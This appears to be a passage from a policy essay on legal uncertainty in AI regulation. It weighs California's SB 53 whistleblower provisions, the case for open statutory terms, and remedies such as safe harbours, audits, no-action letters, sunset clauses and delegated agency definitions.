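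Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) treats the decision in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* as relevant beyond securities law, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case draws the general lesson that the Court will hold whistleblowers to each statute's definitions. SB 53 is more generous than Dodd-Frank in that it expressly protects reports to a superior, but its coverage is less predictable. After 2018 an employee knew that she had to report to the SEC to gain Dodd-Frank's protection, whereas an AI engineer can't make herself a covered employee under SB 53 by reporting to a particular agency.

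The case also limits a remedy that Ganz and Koch hope for in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. They think California could turn a weak law into a good one by interpreting it broadly. Guidance from the attorney general on "covered employee" would help, because he would follow it himself and a company might hesitate to argue against it. But an employee who relied on it would face the same risk Somers did, because California courts decide what a statute means and the employer could challenge the state's reading.

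A critique in Tech Policy Press calls the definition narrow and unprecedented, and faults the Act for lacking a proper time limit and set of remedies. LawAI contrasts the definition with New York's general whistleblower law, which has no threshold of 50 casualties and can protect a report of significant danger to one person. LawAI supports the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when no law has been violated. "Substantial" is also open to interpretation, but an employee would have to answer one question instead of several.

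### The case for leaving terms open

Some uncertainty would remain under the clearest law. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, distinguishes uncertainty about what the law says from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them. Because the last two are pervasive, he thinks people worry too much about the first. Frontier AI partly supports his view. Even if a legislature defined "materially contribute" as raising an attacker's chance of success by at least a tenth, developers would have no reliable way to measure the increase.

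Open terms also leave room to learn. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and using that evidence to write better rules later. A precise definition written in 2023 would have missed much of what happened in 2026, and the fixed compute threshold is already becoming outdated.

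This is a good argument for using open terms in a law about a fast-moving technology, but it depends on someone learning from how companies interpret them. Little could be learned from New York City's hiring law because employers that thought they were exempt kept their reasons private. California will publish only an anonymised annual summary of incident reports, and no company has to explain why it did not report. An open term can therefore stay open for years without anyone learning more about what it should mean.

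A token fine with published reasons, like the one AC-Treuhand received for its first offence, also lets an industry learn from one company's mistake without ruining that company. The employee has no equivalent, because dismissal means losing the job outright.

### Remedies and whom they relieve

Under a safe harbour, a company that takes a stated set of steps has done enough, even if a court might have required more. In the numerical example, a safe harbour at 55 units leads the firm to choose 55 whether the regulator punishes every breach or 60% of them. This saves the firm money under strong enforcement, while under weak enforcement the public benefits because the firm takes more care than it otherwise would. But the regulator may set the level too low. If the right level turns out to be 65, the public bears the 10-unit shortfall and has no claim.

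California's SB 813 creates a system of voluntary audits by state-approved bodies. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An audited developer therefore knows that the audit will carry some weight in a lawsuit, but not how much. The state's criteria for approving auditors are due by May 2027. A large developer can treat an audit as cheap insurance, while a start-up may not be able to afford one.

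In a no-action letter, an agency's staff tell a company that they do not intend to recommend enforcement against the plan it has described. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave such a letter, concerning fair lending law, to Upstart, a lender that uses AI to assess borrowers. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter because it wanted to change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes. Frontier developers would face the same problem more often, since they update their models every few months. Other companies benefit only if the agency publishes its letters, and private plaintiffs can usually ignore them.

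A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This protects companies from a definition that no longer makes sense and forces the legislature to reconsider the term. The public bears the risk that legislators cannot agree and the duty disappears. The clause can also create doubt as the date approaches. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. A developer would have known what applied during that period, but not whether to keep its California compliance staff.

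A delegated definition lets an agency give a term a binding meaning and revise it later. Everyone benefits, including small companies that could not have paid for a test case, and courts have less to decide. The agency takes on the work, and the definition can change with the administration, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council's did. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that take this approach. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to design evaluations for advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release, so a developer would get an answer before releasing a model instead of a penalty afterwards.

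| Remedy | Who gains certainty | Who takes on the cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Companies able to follow the listed steps | The public, if the steps are too weak |
| No-action letter | The company that asks; others if the agency publishes | The agency's staff; any company that relies on a letter in a private lawsuit |
| Sunset clause | Companies, until the expiry date approaches | The public, if the legislature fails to renew |
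| Delegated definition | All companies and the courts | The agency; companies again if a new administration changes the definition |

For frontier models, a binding definition from an expert agency would relieve the most people of uncertainty, and a temporary safe harbour would be a reasonable substitute until such an agency exists. Neither would automatically help whistleblowers. California defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" separately for developers and for employees, so an agency with power over only the developers' definitions would leave the employees' unchanged. The legislature would have to give the agency power over both, or drop the casualty threshold from the employees' definition, since New York's general whistleblower law works without one.
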